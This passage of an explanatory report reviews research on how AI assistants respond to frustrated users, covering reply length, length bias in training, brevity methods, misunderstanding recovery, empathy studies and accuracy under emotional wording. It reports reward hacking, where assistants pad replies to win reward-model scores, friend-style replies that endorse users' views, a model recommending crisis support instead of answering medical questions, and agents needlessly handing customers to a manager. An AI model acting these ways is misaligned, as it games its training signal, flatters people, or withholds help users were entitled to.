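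Each reply would get three scores. For task success, the tester would run the script on a machine without extra packages. For length, the tester would count the words of explanation and the lines of code separately, because one can be short while the other is long. The third score would be the number of unwarranted remarks about the user's mood. "I can tell you're frustrated" would be unwarranted after the calm or terse message. After the frustrated message, in which the user says how they feel, a brief acknowledgement would be acceptable, but a guess that they are having a terrible day would not. Whoever scores success and length shouldn't see which message the user sent.

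A shorter reply to the frustrated user is an improvement only if the script still works and the reply includes everything the user needs. A model that gives the same reply to all three messages hasn't necessarily failed, since the best reply to each may be a working script and one line on how to run it.

The test would need many tasks. If a model succeeds with one wording but not the other on 20% of tasks, then with 200 tasks and one reply to each version, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about six percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take roughly 850 tasks. Several replies per version would also help, because results vary so much between runs of the same conversation.

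In a second stage, a simulator could continue each conversation for a few turns, with the same goal and facts in every version. This would catch replies that seem good because they are short but force the user to ask follow-up questions.

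## Should a frustrated user get a shorter reply or a different one?

The right reply depends on what went wrong. If the assistant ignored a condition, a shorter answer won't help unless it meets that condition. Cutting words may be enough when the answer is correct but hard to find in a page of text. The two problems are easy to confuse because they often occur together. In the file-renaming session, the first script is eighty lines long and needs a package that the user can't install, so cutting it to twenty lines would not make it run.

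### How much of a reply is unnecessary?

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured unnecessary length with a benchmark called YapBench. It contains 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, 118 ask for one line of code or a command, and 60 are empty or too vague to act on, such as "it doesn't work". For each prompt the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. A reply's YapScore is the number of characters it adds:

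YapScore = max(0, length of the reply − length of the minimal answer)

For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A model that answers "George Orwell wrote 1984." uses 25 and scores 12. A model's overall score is the average of its median scores on the three kinds of prompt.

Among 76 models available by the end of 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall score, at 22.7 extra characters. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8 and was still in the top ten. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21 across 57 models). The kind of prompt mattered more for some models. For example, GPT-5.2 typically added 21 characters to a line of code but 190 to its reply to a vague message.

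Frustrated people may well send vague messages like some of the prompts in YapBench. The minimal answer to most of them is a short question, but many models guess at the problem and offer general help. Each YapBench prompt stands alone, though, while in a real session "it doesn't work" usually refers to something the assistant has just written. The benchmark also can't show how much of a 400-word answer to a harder question is padding.

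### Why training favours long replies

Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. A reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), longer replies tend to get higher ratings in this data. The reward model therefore learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the assistant can raise its score by writing more.

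Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable and the rejected one less so. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this still pushes the assistant towards longer replies if the preferred replies are systematically longer.

Replies can improve without getting longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average reply length of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). Another method, GR3, which rescales the reward to discourage padding, kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8.

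Developers can also overcorrect for wordiness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer correct answers to wrong ones in school mathematics, using a concise and a wordy version of each correct answer. An older reward model favoured wordiness, but some of the best recent ones penalised it. An assistant trained with a reward model that penalises wordiness could learn to leave out explanations that users need.

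### What an instruction to be brief costs

A developer can also shorten replies without retraining the model. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MinimalLM, which first instructs the model to give a complete answer in about 200 words. As the reply grows, MinimalLM makes the model more likely to stop, but only at the end of a sentence or a finished block of code. If the reply still reaches the maximum length, MinimalLM trims any unfinished sentence.

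MinimalLM cut token use by 47.6% across 330 questions and three small models. The average quality score, assigned by another language model, fell from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. Cutting off the original replies to save as many tokens gave a score of 6.46, so having a model write a short answer works much better than cutting off a longer one.

The instruction accounted for most of the reduction in tokens. By itself, it cut token use by 45.3% and scored 8.07, although the reduction ranged from 17.5% for one model to 68.4% for another.

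A reply can end neatly and still omit something the user asked for. The judging model flagged omissions in 12.6% of ordinary replies and 22.9% of MinimalLM's, but it agreed poorly with human readers on this point and flagged too many. A person who read 24 of MinimalLM's replies judged none incomplete. It is therefore uncertain how much more MinimalLM's replies omit than ordinary ones.

A fixed word limit also works poorly for some questions. In one example, a programming answer shrank from 784 to 300 tokens, while an already short mathematics answer grew from 183 to 260.

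### What users say about length

None of the studies of length preferences described here tested frustrated users. In the largest, *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models about tasks they chose and privately noted their reactions to the replies. GPT-5.4 classified 72.2% of the reactions as approving, 11.9% as objections to missing or irrelevant content, 6.4% as objections to tone or layout, and 6.1% as objections to length, level of detail or breadth. Objections to content were about twice as common as objections to length or scope, and some people in the last group may have wanted more detail.

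Objections to length and scope became less common later in conversations, and approval rose from 67% to 79%. This is some evidence against shortening every reply as a session goes on. But each task lasted at most ten minutes, which was probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

Many people kept their objections to themselves. Jin and colleagues extracted 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction from people's private notes but only 450 from their messages in the same conversations. An assistant that shortens its replies only when asked will miss some people who want a shorter reply.

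People's behavior with long answers can also differ from their stated preferences. In the relevant part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which had just 11 participants, people more often scanned the longer answers for relevant passages. When asked about length, however, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the same tasks with different simulated users. One simulated traveller, the "concise decider", wanted compact replies but also control over the final choice. The models averaged 63.9 out of 100 on meeting this traveller's expressed needs, compared with 97.7 for a traveller who wanted detailed comparisons.

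Long replies were not the main reason for the low score. The concise decider seldom asked for brevity, but in 92.7% of applicable cases asked for a short reason and a chance to respond before an irreversible choice. The models earned only 62.1% of the available credit on that request. Someone who writes briefly may care more about being consulted than about reply length.

Assistants may already adjust the length of their replies to a user's manner. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) simulated 18,000 cooking conversations with three models. Replies to users who asked many engaged questions were up to 90% longer and contained up to 38% more pieces of information than replies to users who typed clipped commands such as "next". Rude users received wordy replies that conveyed less information for the energy used. If this holds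 for real people, the angriest users get longer replies but no more help.

The clipped style was also the most common among the 30 real people whose conversations the simulation drew on, with 16 using it. A clipped message is not necessarily a request for less information.

### When does a shorter reply save time?

At 240 words a minute, a person needs about 67 minutes to read forty 400-word replies, or 16,000 words. Cutting each reply to 150 words would reduce that to 25 minutes. People who scan would save less time.

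Shorter replies stop saving time if they lead to too many follow-up questions. Suppose a shorter reply saves S words of reading and raises the chance of a follow-up by d, and each follow-up takes as long as reading C words. The shorter reply saves time on average if d × C is less than S. For example, cutting a reply from 400 to 150 words saves 250. If a follow-up takes as long as reading 1,000 words, or about four minutes, the cut saves time only if it raises the chance of a follow-up by less than 25 percentage points.

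The cost of a follow-up makes a large difference:

| Time a follow-up costs | Equivalent in words | Largest increase in follow-ups that still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 240 | Any increase pays |
| About 4 minutes | 1,000 | 25 percentage points |
| 20 minutes | 4,800 | 5 percentage points |

The first row might describe someone who asks what a term means. The last might describe someone who has to restore their files because the assistant left out a warning about a command they ran.

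In a rough example based on MinimalLM's figures, cutting 47.6% from a 400-word reply saves about 190 words. The judging model marked 10.3 percentage points more replies as missing parts. If each of those led to a follow-up that added 1,000 words, the average addition would be 103 words per reply, so the user would still save about 87 words. The 103-word figure is probably too high, because the judging model overcounted omissions.

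However, the calculation doesn't penalize an omission that the user never notices. In Deng and colleagues' medical consultations, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 on meeting the needs that patients expressed, but only 41.0 on covering the questions it should have asked them. In one case it satisfied a hurried patient who wanted to focus on next steps, but it covered only 26.9% of the expected questions, and the patient had no way of knowing what it had failed to ask. It covered 69.2% with a more forthcoming patient who had the same condition.

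Short replies don't guarantee short conversations. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested agents that handle customer complaints. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest replies but had some of the longest conversations, while GPT-4o wrote the longest replies and had relatively short conversations. A team that wants users to read less should therefore count the total words in each conversation where the problem was solved.

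### Finding the misunderstanding

If the reply is wrong, the assistant has to work out which part of the conversation it misread. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* introduces a method for this called Loci. The program keeps a list of everything the user might want, and its reading of each exchange rules some possibilities out. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates how likely each remaining possibility is, including those it had ruled out earlier. Each earlier reading then gets a score equal to the total probability of the possibilities it excluded:

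cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every possibility x that reading i excluded

Here b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants x. A high score means the reading excludes things the user probably wants. Loci discards readings with high scores, prompts the user to confirm those with intermediate scores, and keeps the rest.

In the file-renaming session, the assistant reads "no" at turn 9 as a rejection of the whole script and writes a new one. Suppose the program treats "shorter" at turn 11 as a rejection of the new script, and now estimates a 0.7 probability that the user wanted to keep the old one. The assistant's reading of turn 9 excluded that possibility, so that reading gets a score of 0.7. If the thresholds are, say, 0.3 and 0.8, the score falls between them, and the assistant would ask, "Did you only mean no to the undo option?"

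The researchers tested Loci mainly on games of 20 questions, in which a model tries to guess what the user has in mind. After a wrong guess in free conversation, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer further interactions than the best alternative, depending on the subject. It averaged 8.1 further interactions, compared with 41.8 for starting again. In another comparison, recovery took 41.1% fewer interactions when Loci, rather than the model that had made the mistakes, chose which readings to check.

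The comparison is harder on restarting than real life is, because the restarted model retained only the fact that its last guess was wrong, while a person who opens a new chat can state the ignored condition in the first line. On hotel and travel requests, where the model could ask directly for each requirement, Loci needed 2.6 interactions and restarting needed 3.2.

Loci also requires a complete list of what the user might want and a user who doesn't change their mind. Few requests for a program allow such a list. The tests were also based on the assumption that users answer every check reliably. But in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions from one version of the assistant, and the others often moved on to a related question.

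Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) take a different approach, called Reasoning Inception (ReIn). A second model checks the conversation for known kinds of trouble. If it finds one, it writes a recovery plan and inserts it into the agent's reasoning before the agent replies. If the user's request is ambiguous, the agent has to file an internal report and still do what the user wanted. If the service doesn't support the request, the agent has to explain the limit and pass the user to a person.

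The researchers tested ReIn on 98 airline and shopping tasks, adding an ambiguous or unsupported request to the start of each conversation. Without a plan, agents almost never succeeded with ambiguous requests and succeeded with about 20% of unsupported ones. Giving the agent a plan from a second model raised success substantially, whichever model they used to write it. In the main comparison, ReIn also did better than putting recovery instructions in the agent's prompt.

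The near-zero result is partly due to the scoring. Success with an ambiguous request required the internal report, which the researchers had just introduced and the agent's original instructions didn't mention. An agent could have given the customer exactly what they wanted and still failed. Every test conversation also began with a real problem, so the results don't show how often ReIn would interrupt a conversation that was going well.

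### Matching the reply to the cause

The file-renaming session contains three different causes of trouble, and a small change to it adds a fourth.

| Cause | Where it occurs | A reply that addresses it | Effect of brevity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Turns 2 and 4 | A script that uses only what comes with Python | None, because a shorter script would still need a package |
| Wrong assumption | Turn 10 | Keep the working script and drop the undo option | Little, because a shorter rewrite would still replace a script that worked |
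| Excess length | Turns 6, 8 and 12 | The same function in fewer lines | Solves the problem if the script still works |
| Impossible request | Nowhere, unless the machine has no Python | State the limit and offer another route | May hide the reason and invite another attempt |

At turn 4, the assistant doesn't need to ask anything, since the user has stated the condition twice. It should check the new script against that condition before sending it. It can then say in one sentence that the script needs no installation, which is what the user most wants to confirm.

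At turn 10, it is safest to read "no" as an answer to the question the assistant has just asked. The reply "OK, no undo option. The script stays as it is" takes a few seconds to read, and the user can easily correct it if they meant something else. A rewrite risks breaking code that works. In one of Deng and colleagues' programming conversations, the user asked for a tidier version of a solution, and the new version left out an argument that a function needed.

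At turn 12, cutting only the explanation misses the point, because most of the length is in the code. Five lines are enough:

```python
from datetime import date
from pathlib import Path
for f in list(Path("my_folder").iterdir()):
    if f.is_file() and not f.name.startswith("."):
        f.rename(f.with_name(f"{date.today()}_{f.name}"))
```

The reply still needs a short explanation with the code. The user has to replace "my_folder" with the name of their own folder. Running the script twice adds the date twice, and the script can't restore the old names, so it is wise to try it on a copy first. The script also treats a file as hidden if its name starts with a dot, which is the convention on Mac and Linux but not on Windows. Leaving out these warnings would shorten the reply, but a user who ran the script twice on a large folder could spend far more time repairing the names than they saved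 by reading less.

If the machine had no Python, no rewrite of the script could meet the user's condition. The assistant should say so and offer a script for the computer's built-in command line. In 28.5% of the conversations with friction that Shao and colleagues studied, the trouble came from limits on what the model could do, so this is common. Another confident attempt would waste the user's time, and so would a bare "I can't do that", which doesn't tell them what to try next.

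In customer service, the next step may be to transfer the customer to a person, but AI agents also do this unnecessarily. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, the correct procedure was to restore a customer's service and close the case. Seventeen of the 20 models restored the service and then transferred the customer to a manager.

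## Do people do better when a system responds to their frustration?

People often like a system more, and sometimes keep using it longer, when it acknowledges their frustration. There is much less evidence that they get more done. Most experiments have measured mood, opinions of the system or persistence, and the few that measured learning found that emotional support helped only some people.

### A computer that apologised

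*This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999; full paper published in 2002) describes the best-known experiment, in which a computer frustrated people and then responded to their frustration. Seventy people played an adventure game for five minutes. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on, as if the web connection were slow.

Each person then filled in one of three on-screen questionnaires. One asked nothing about problems or feelings. Another let people describe both, but the computer didn't respond to what they wrote. The third asked mostly the same questions, but the computer responded when people said how frustrated they were. It restated the feeling, asked "Is that about right?", expressed empathy and apologised for its part in the bad experience.

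Everyone then played a deliberately boring version without delays, which they could stop after three minutes. Those who had received the supportive replies played longer than either of the other groups. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations from people given the questionnaire that ignored feelings, and about 1.2 from those who had vented without a response. Those who had vented played no longer than those given the questionnaire.

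Klein and colleagues measured how long people kept playing, and they interpret longer play as a sign of relief. But supportive replies also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen. If the replies worked by relieving frustration, they should have had a larger effect on people whose game did freeze. The study found no significant difference between the two effects, although with 11 or 12 people in each group it could easily have missed one. People may simply have liked the polite computer. Playing a dull game for longer also may not benefit the player.

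The computer in this experiment asked people how they felt, so it didn't have to infer their mood. The second game had no delays, whichever questionnaire people had filled in. The experiment therefore compares a repair plus an acknowledgement with a repair alone, and can't show what an apology achieves when the fault continues.

*Empathic agents to reduce user frustration* (Hone, 2006) reported three further studies, with 42 participants in total, which also found that such support could reduce frustration. Characters with a visible face or body seemed to work better than text alone, and female characters perhaps better than male ones, but these differences are uncertain with so few participants. In *Computers that care*, an experiment with 96 people, participants found a character that showed empathy more likeable, trustworthy and supportive. These opinions of the character don't show that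 people did better at anything.

An acknowledgement can also change whom people blame. In *Interface agents to alleviate online frustration*, Baylor and Rosenberg-Kima (2006) used an error message to stop students from answering a survey. An animated character then apologised, expressed empathy or stayed silent. After an apology or an expression of empathy, students were more likely to blame the program than themselves. They found the character more sincere when it expressed empathy.

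The most frustrated people may react badly to such a system. *The effectiveness of social agents in reducing user frustration* (Jaksic, Branco and colleagues, 2006) tested a character that reacted to people's facial expressions while they browsed a shopping website. Moderately frustrated people said it somewhat reduced their frustration, but highly frustrated people said it often made things worse. One possible reason is that the character reacted to their faces without asking, whereas Klein and colleagues' computer responded to what people had told it. The studies differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

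### Tutors that respond to emotion

Educational software provides the best evidence on performance, because researchers can test what people have learned. AutoTutor teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. Its affect-sensitive version monitored the learner's messages, posture and face for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. It responded with encouragement, often blaming the material rather than the learner, and its animated face and voice expressed a matching emotion.

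*I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, reviews a 2010 experiment that randomly assigned 84 learners to the original or the affect-sensitive version for two 30-minute sessions. The affect-sensitive version helped learners with little prior knowledge, but only in the second session. It was less effective than the original for learners who already knew more in the first session. According to a University of Memphis leaflet promoting the invention, beginners' learning improved by about three quarters of a letter grade. Encouragement may help more once a beginner has struggled for a while, and may distract someone who is managing well, but the experiment didn't test why the timing mattered.

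Other tutors had less success. One system monitored learners' voices for uncertainty and gave an extra explanation when they answered correctly but sounded unsure. The experiment divided 72 learners into three groups, which received these explanations when they sounded unsure, at random moments, or not at all. Including the random group helped separate the benefit of good timing from that of extra teaching. Learners who received well-timed explanations did slightly better than the other two groups, but the difference could have been due to chance. The system also missed some chances to help because it made errors in detecting uncertainty.

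D'Mello and colleagues also describe an experiment with 61 children in which an on-screen companion mirrored their expressions or offered emotional support. Neither had a significant overall effect on frustration or perseverance. In another experiment, with 80 learners, motivational messages did not improve learning, but people preferred the version that sent them, so a product team relying on preferences alone would have judged the messages a success.

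A tutor shouldn't always try to remove difficulty. In two experiments with 63 and 76 learners, on-screen characters contradicted each other about flawed scientific studies. Learners who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, but the contradictions had no effect on the other learners. Attentive learners are more likely to notice a contradiction, which may explain part of this result. D'Mello and colleagues call confusion productive when it is about the material and the learner has the ability and help to resolve it.

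Confusion differs from frustration, however, and people can be less frustrated while learning more. In another experiment, 93 people studied the US Constitution. Some imagined that they were checking the text for errors as part of applying for a job at a law firm. They reported less frustration and learned more than people who checked for errors without imagining the job. The material was just as difficult, but the task seemed more worthwhile.

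The right goal therefore depends on what the person wants. Someone learning to program may benefit from working out why a script fails, but the user in the file-renaming session only wants the files renamed.

### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found that giving a customer-service chatbot a name and a face, as many companies do, can backfire with angry customers. In the experiments, people imagined a problem with a camera order and then chatted with a scripted bot. The version of the story meant to make them angry added details such as long waits and transfers between representatives. The plain bot called itself "the Automated Customer Service Center", while the humanlike one was called Jamie, said "I" and usually had a picture.

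The table gives average ratings from three of the experiments and from an extra one on sadness. In every case, the chat ended without clearly solving the problem.

| Customer's mood | What people rated | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry | The company, 1 to 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
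| Angry | Intention to buy, 1 to 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for neutral customers. The opposite results for anger and sadness suggest that responding to every negative mood in the same way would be a mistake.

In the experiment on ratings of the company, all 365 participants read the angry story. For some, the bot answered the question and confirmed that the camera would arrive in time. These participants rated the company higher, and whether the bot was humanlike no longer had a significant effect on their ratings. This suggests that solving the problem removed the harm from a humanlike bot, but the formal test of that change fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

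Crolic and colleagues think that a humanlike bot disappoints people by raising their expectations. Before the chat, people expected more from the humanlike bot, Jamie (5.50 on a seven-point scale), than from the plain bot (4.94), but afterwards they rated the two about equally. In a further experiment, warning people that the bot might not be able to help removed the difference in expectations, and the harm to ratings of the company also faded. These results fit the explanation, but a test of whether expectations matter more for angry customers than for others was inconclusive.

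The researchers also analysed 461,689 real chats with a phone company's humanlike bot, 34,639 of which customers had rated. Angry customers who addressed the bot by name gave lower ratings, though the result was barely statistically significant. The researchers took using the name as a sign of treating the bot like a person, but an angry customer may use it sarcastically.

These experiments are often relevant to discussions of empathy, but they tested the bot's name, picture and use of the word "I", and the bot did not acknowledge anyone's anger. The experiments also can't separate anger from frustration, because the researchers checked the angry stories by averaging how angry and how frustrated people said they would feel.

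None of the experiments in this section directly compares an apology, an explanation and a fix. Crolic and colleagues come closest by varying whether the bot solved the problem, and Baylor and Rosenberg-Kima compared an apology with empathy. A company deciding which response to prioritize would need a trial that gave customers each one separately and in combination.

### Trials with language models

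Recent work with language models also suggests that competence matters more than warmth. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people each had 18 exchanges with it and rated their frustration on a seven-point scale. Raising competence from minimal to maximal lowered frustration by 2.16 points, while the same change in warmth lowered it by 0.74. Most of each reduction occurred between the minimal and medium levels.

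The ratio of roughly three to one depends on how bad the researchers made the least competent chatbot, so it may not apply elsewhere. The chatbot's own behaviour caused the frustration, so the study tested how to avoid annoying people more than how to help them once they are annoyed. The researchers say in their discussion that high warmth without competence increased frustration, but the averages they report show only that warmth reduced it overall.

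Another 57 people used versions of the chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy, meaning signs that the chatbot understood the person's state of mind, lowered frustration by about 0.6 points. Affective empathy, in which the chatbot seemed to share the feeling, had no significant effect on frustration. Cognitive empathy also made the chatbot seem more competent, which may be why it helped. This is a reason for an assistant to show it has understood the problem ("You can't install anything, so this version doesn't need a package") instead of saying it shares the user's frustration.

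A system that adapts during its replies produced mixed results. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) used a webcam to estimate whether people were engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. While a small Llama model was writing, the system could switch it at the end of a sentence to summarising, simplifying, giving an example, using an analogy or acknowledging the person's feelings. Twenty people used Aura, the ordinary Llama model and GPT-4o to learn the difference between commonly confused concepts.

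| Average result | Aura | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the assistant | 73 seconds | 100 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Accuracy on new examples | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| Reported frustration | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

People spent less time with Aura and were about as accurate afterwards. The differences in frustration were not significant. Eleven of the 20 participants ranked Aura first. Some praised it for being concise, though one found its analogies "weird".

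Shorter replies could explain the whole saving in time. All three systems displayed text one character at a time, with a delay of 0.05 per character, presumably in seconds. At that speed, displaying about 400 fewer characters, or roughly 65 words, would save the 20 seconds that people saved compared with GPT-4o. The study didn't test a version that changed style at random or one that always wrote briefly, so it can't show whether reading people's faces made any difference.

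The evidence on voice systems has similar gaps. In *The influence of dialogue flow on stress levels when booking healthcare appointments*, by Kravcik, Reiswich and colleagues, 12 people wearing wrist sensors each made four calls to a medical practice's phone assistant. A program trained on other people's data estimated their stress from skin temperature and sweating. It detected stress much less often when callers used a system based on a language model than when they used an older scripted one.

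The study compared two systems, neither of which changed its behaviour in response to a caller's stress. Each person used the new system for only one call, which the paper lists last. If that call was also made last, people may have been calmer simply because they were used to the procedure.

*Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts to emotion, but its human evaluation measured only how suitable the replies sounded. Twenty people listened to neutral-sounding questions, read which emotion the user supposedly felt, and rated replies from seven systems. They were judging replies to someone else and had no task of their own for the assistant to help with.

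Ratings of this kind can also miss harm. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), telling models to respond like a friend made their replies more soothing but also more likely to endorse the user's view of events. Lay raters, by majority vote, noticed only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed. They rated the friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style replies, which endorsed the user's view less.

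### Which older results still apply?

The finding most likely to carry over is that an acknowledgement works best alongside a solution. In Klein and colleagues' experiment the fault had gone, and in Crolic and colleagues' how the bot presented itself mattered little once it had solved the problem. Kadambi and colleagues' results with a language model are consistent with this. The reason is that, whatever the technology, the person still wants to reach the blocked goal.

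The large effect that Klein and colleagues found may be smaller today, because an apology from a computer was a novelty in 1999 and current assistants apologise constantly. In tests by Shim and colleagues, no model gained a clear advantage by apologising more to impatient simulated users. An apology also implies that the assistant will do better, so it may backfire if the next reply repeats the mistake. At turn 4 of the file-renaming session, the assistant apologised but repeated its mistake, and the user's angriest message followed.

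AutoTutor's uneven results probably carry over to text assistants too, because beginners and experts still need different kinds of help. The size of the benefit is less certain because AutoTutor could detect posture and facial expressions, which a text assistant can't, and its original version was far less flexible than a modern language model.

The effect of humanlike design is harder to predict. Nearly all assistants now say "I", and many have names, so users may no longer expect more from one that does. But fluent writing could raise expectations further than a cartoon picture did. Crolic and colleagues' warning about the bot's limits is still easy to test.

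### Has anyone tested brevity by itself?

None of these experiments tests whether a shorter reply helps a frustrated person when the content stays the same. Aura comes closest, but it also changed vocabulary, examples and tone, and it required replies of at least 500 characters.

A suitable trial would frustrate half of the participants, perhaps by having the assistant ignore one of their requirements twice, and leave the others calm. It would then randomly give people in both halves either a long or a short reply, with the same working solution and essential warnings in each. The researchers would measure how long people took to finish, how many mistakes they made and how frustrated they felt afterwards.

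If short replies helped frustrated and calm people equally, the assistant should write briefly for everyone and would not need to detect frustration. Adapting to frustration is worthwhile only if short replies help frustrated people more, and showing that takes a much larger trial. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial split evenly between frustrated and calm people would need about 200 participants to detect an overall benefit of 0.4 standard deviations. It would need about 800 to detect a benefit that is 0.4 standard deviations larger for frustrated people than for calm ones.

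## Does a user's frustration change how accurate the answers are?

In most recent tests, models answer frustrated messages about as accurately as neutral ones that contain the same information. The main exceptions are some small models. An assistant may reasonably change its tone or reply length for a frustrated user, but it should give the same facts and put as much work into the task. Users would probably agree, since a chatbot's competence reduced frustration far more than its warmth did in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues.

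Accuracy is only a partial test of this standard, because a model that makes less effort and skips a check may still get an easy question right.

### Frustrated words and frustrated voices

The recordings that Luo and colleagues used to test whether models can hear frustration also contained tasks for the models to solve. The 353 tasks came from four standard tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and following instructions. Each task had four clips, one for each combination of neutral or frustrated wording and neutral or frustrated voice, making 1,412 clips in total.

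A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the frustrated wording. It added lines such as "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully", but the researchers told it not to add insults, threats, deadlines or new facts. To isolate the effect of tone, they dropped 47 of the 400 tasks in which the frustrated version had lost or changed something, often the list of possible answers. But real frustrated users may also leave things out ("same as before, but working this time"), which alone could lead to worse answers.

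The table shows each model's accuracy with neutral wording and a neutral voice, and how many percentage points that accuracy rose or fell when either the wording or the voice was frustrated.

| Model | Accuracy when both are neutral | Change with frustrated wording | Change with frustrated voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.2% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | +1.0 | +3.0 |
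| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 76.5% | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 75.1% | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 71.0% | +2.6 | +7.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64.7% | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 31.3% | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 22.5% | −0.2 | −2.0 |

Frustrated wording lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points across the eight models. None of the individual changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Small losses remain possible, and for Doubao and Muse Spark the margin of error includes losses of more than five points, the smallest change the researchers treat as important.

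Muse Spark also scored 10.1 points lower on following instructions when prompts expressed frustration. That could be chance, because the study made 32 such comparisons, each of one model on one test, and one or two would look significant even if wording had no effect. The comparison is still worth repeating, since ignored instructions are a common cause of frustration.

### Did the model notice?

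An unchanged answer shows that a model is robust to a user's frustration only if the model detected the frustration. A model that missed it might answer differently if it had detected it. Luo and colleagues therefore sort their results into four "regimes", according to whether the model detected the frustration and whether its accuracy changed.

| | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy changed |
|---|---|---|
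| **Frustration perceived** | Genuine robustness: all eight models with frustrated wording | Affect-driven drift: no model |
| **Frustration not perceived** | Unperceived invariance: seven models with a frustrated voice | Unperceived sensitivity: MiMo-V2.6-Flash with a frustrated voice |

A model counts as perceiving frustration in the wording if frustrated wording raises the share of clips it labels "frustrated" by more than ten percentage points. The same rule applies to the voice, and nine of the ten human listeners in the study met it. Accuracy counts as changed if it moves by more than five points and by more than the margin of error.

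The models could often recognise frustration from the wording but almost never from the voice alone, although human listeners often could. Their steady accuracy with a frustrated voice therefore doesn't show how accurate they will be once they can detect frustration in it. Luo and colleagues warn that training models to do this could cause affect-driven drift, so developers should test accuracy again whenever a new version gets better at recognising tone.

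MiMo-V2.6-Flash's accuracy rose by 7.7 points when the user's voice sounded frustrated, even though the model almost never reported hearing frustration. The gain appeared in all four tests but disappeared when the wording was frustrated too. The cause is unclear, but the result suggests that tone of voice can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't report it.

The term "genuine robustness" slightly overstates the evidence. The models judged the tone in a separate request, not while solving the task. Their labels show that they can detect frustration from the words when asked about emotion, but they may not have detected it at all while working on a mathematics problem.

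The study also used only synthetic English speech, and each conversation had a single turn. The frustrated wording complained of carelessness before the model had made any mistakes. In a real session, the earlier mistakes are still in the model's input and can lower accuracy whatever the user's tone. In Shim and colleagues' simulated multi-turn booking conversations, some models did complete fewer tasks with impatient users.

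### Angry sentences in text

Luo and colleagues reviewed earlier research on text and found a similar pattern. Some studies reported that emotional or polite wording changed a model's accuracy, but controlled replications found the effects were small and varied between models.

A newer study, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), added emotional phrases to factual questions. Angry phrases written by people lowered accuracy by about 0.1%, while encouraging ones raised it by 2.2%. A 0.1% drop is far too small to support the researchers' suggestion that the model may have given up some accuracy to please a frustrated user.

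Emotional language can affect smaller models more strongly. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, placed a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions and tasks. One of the angry sentences was "I'm so frustrated right now." The table gives the scores of two models that are small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

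| Test | Llama 3.1, no emotion | Llama 3.1, angry | DeepSeek-R1, no emotion | DeepSeek-R1, angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 44% | 56% | 83% | 78% |
| Medical reasoning | 43% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Honesty under pressure | 36% | 36% | 62% | 72% |

The largest drop in accuracy was in Llama's medical reasoning. Llama sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by recommending crisis support instead of answering it. Across all four emotions, it scored 42% on medical reasoning when the emotional sentence came first and 17% when it came last. One explanation is that the model treated the final sentence as the one it had to respond to. The medical test used only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

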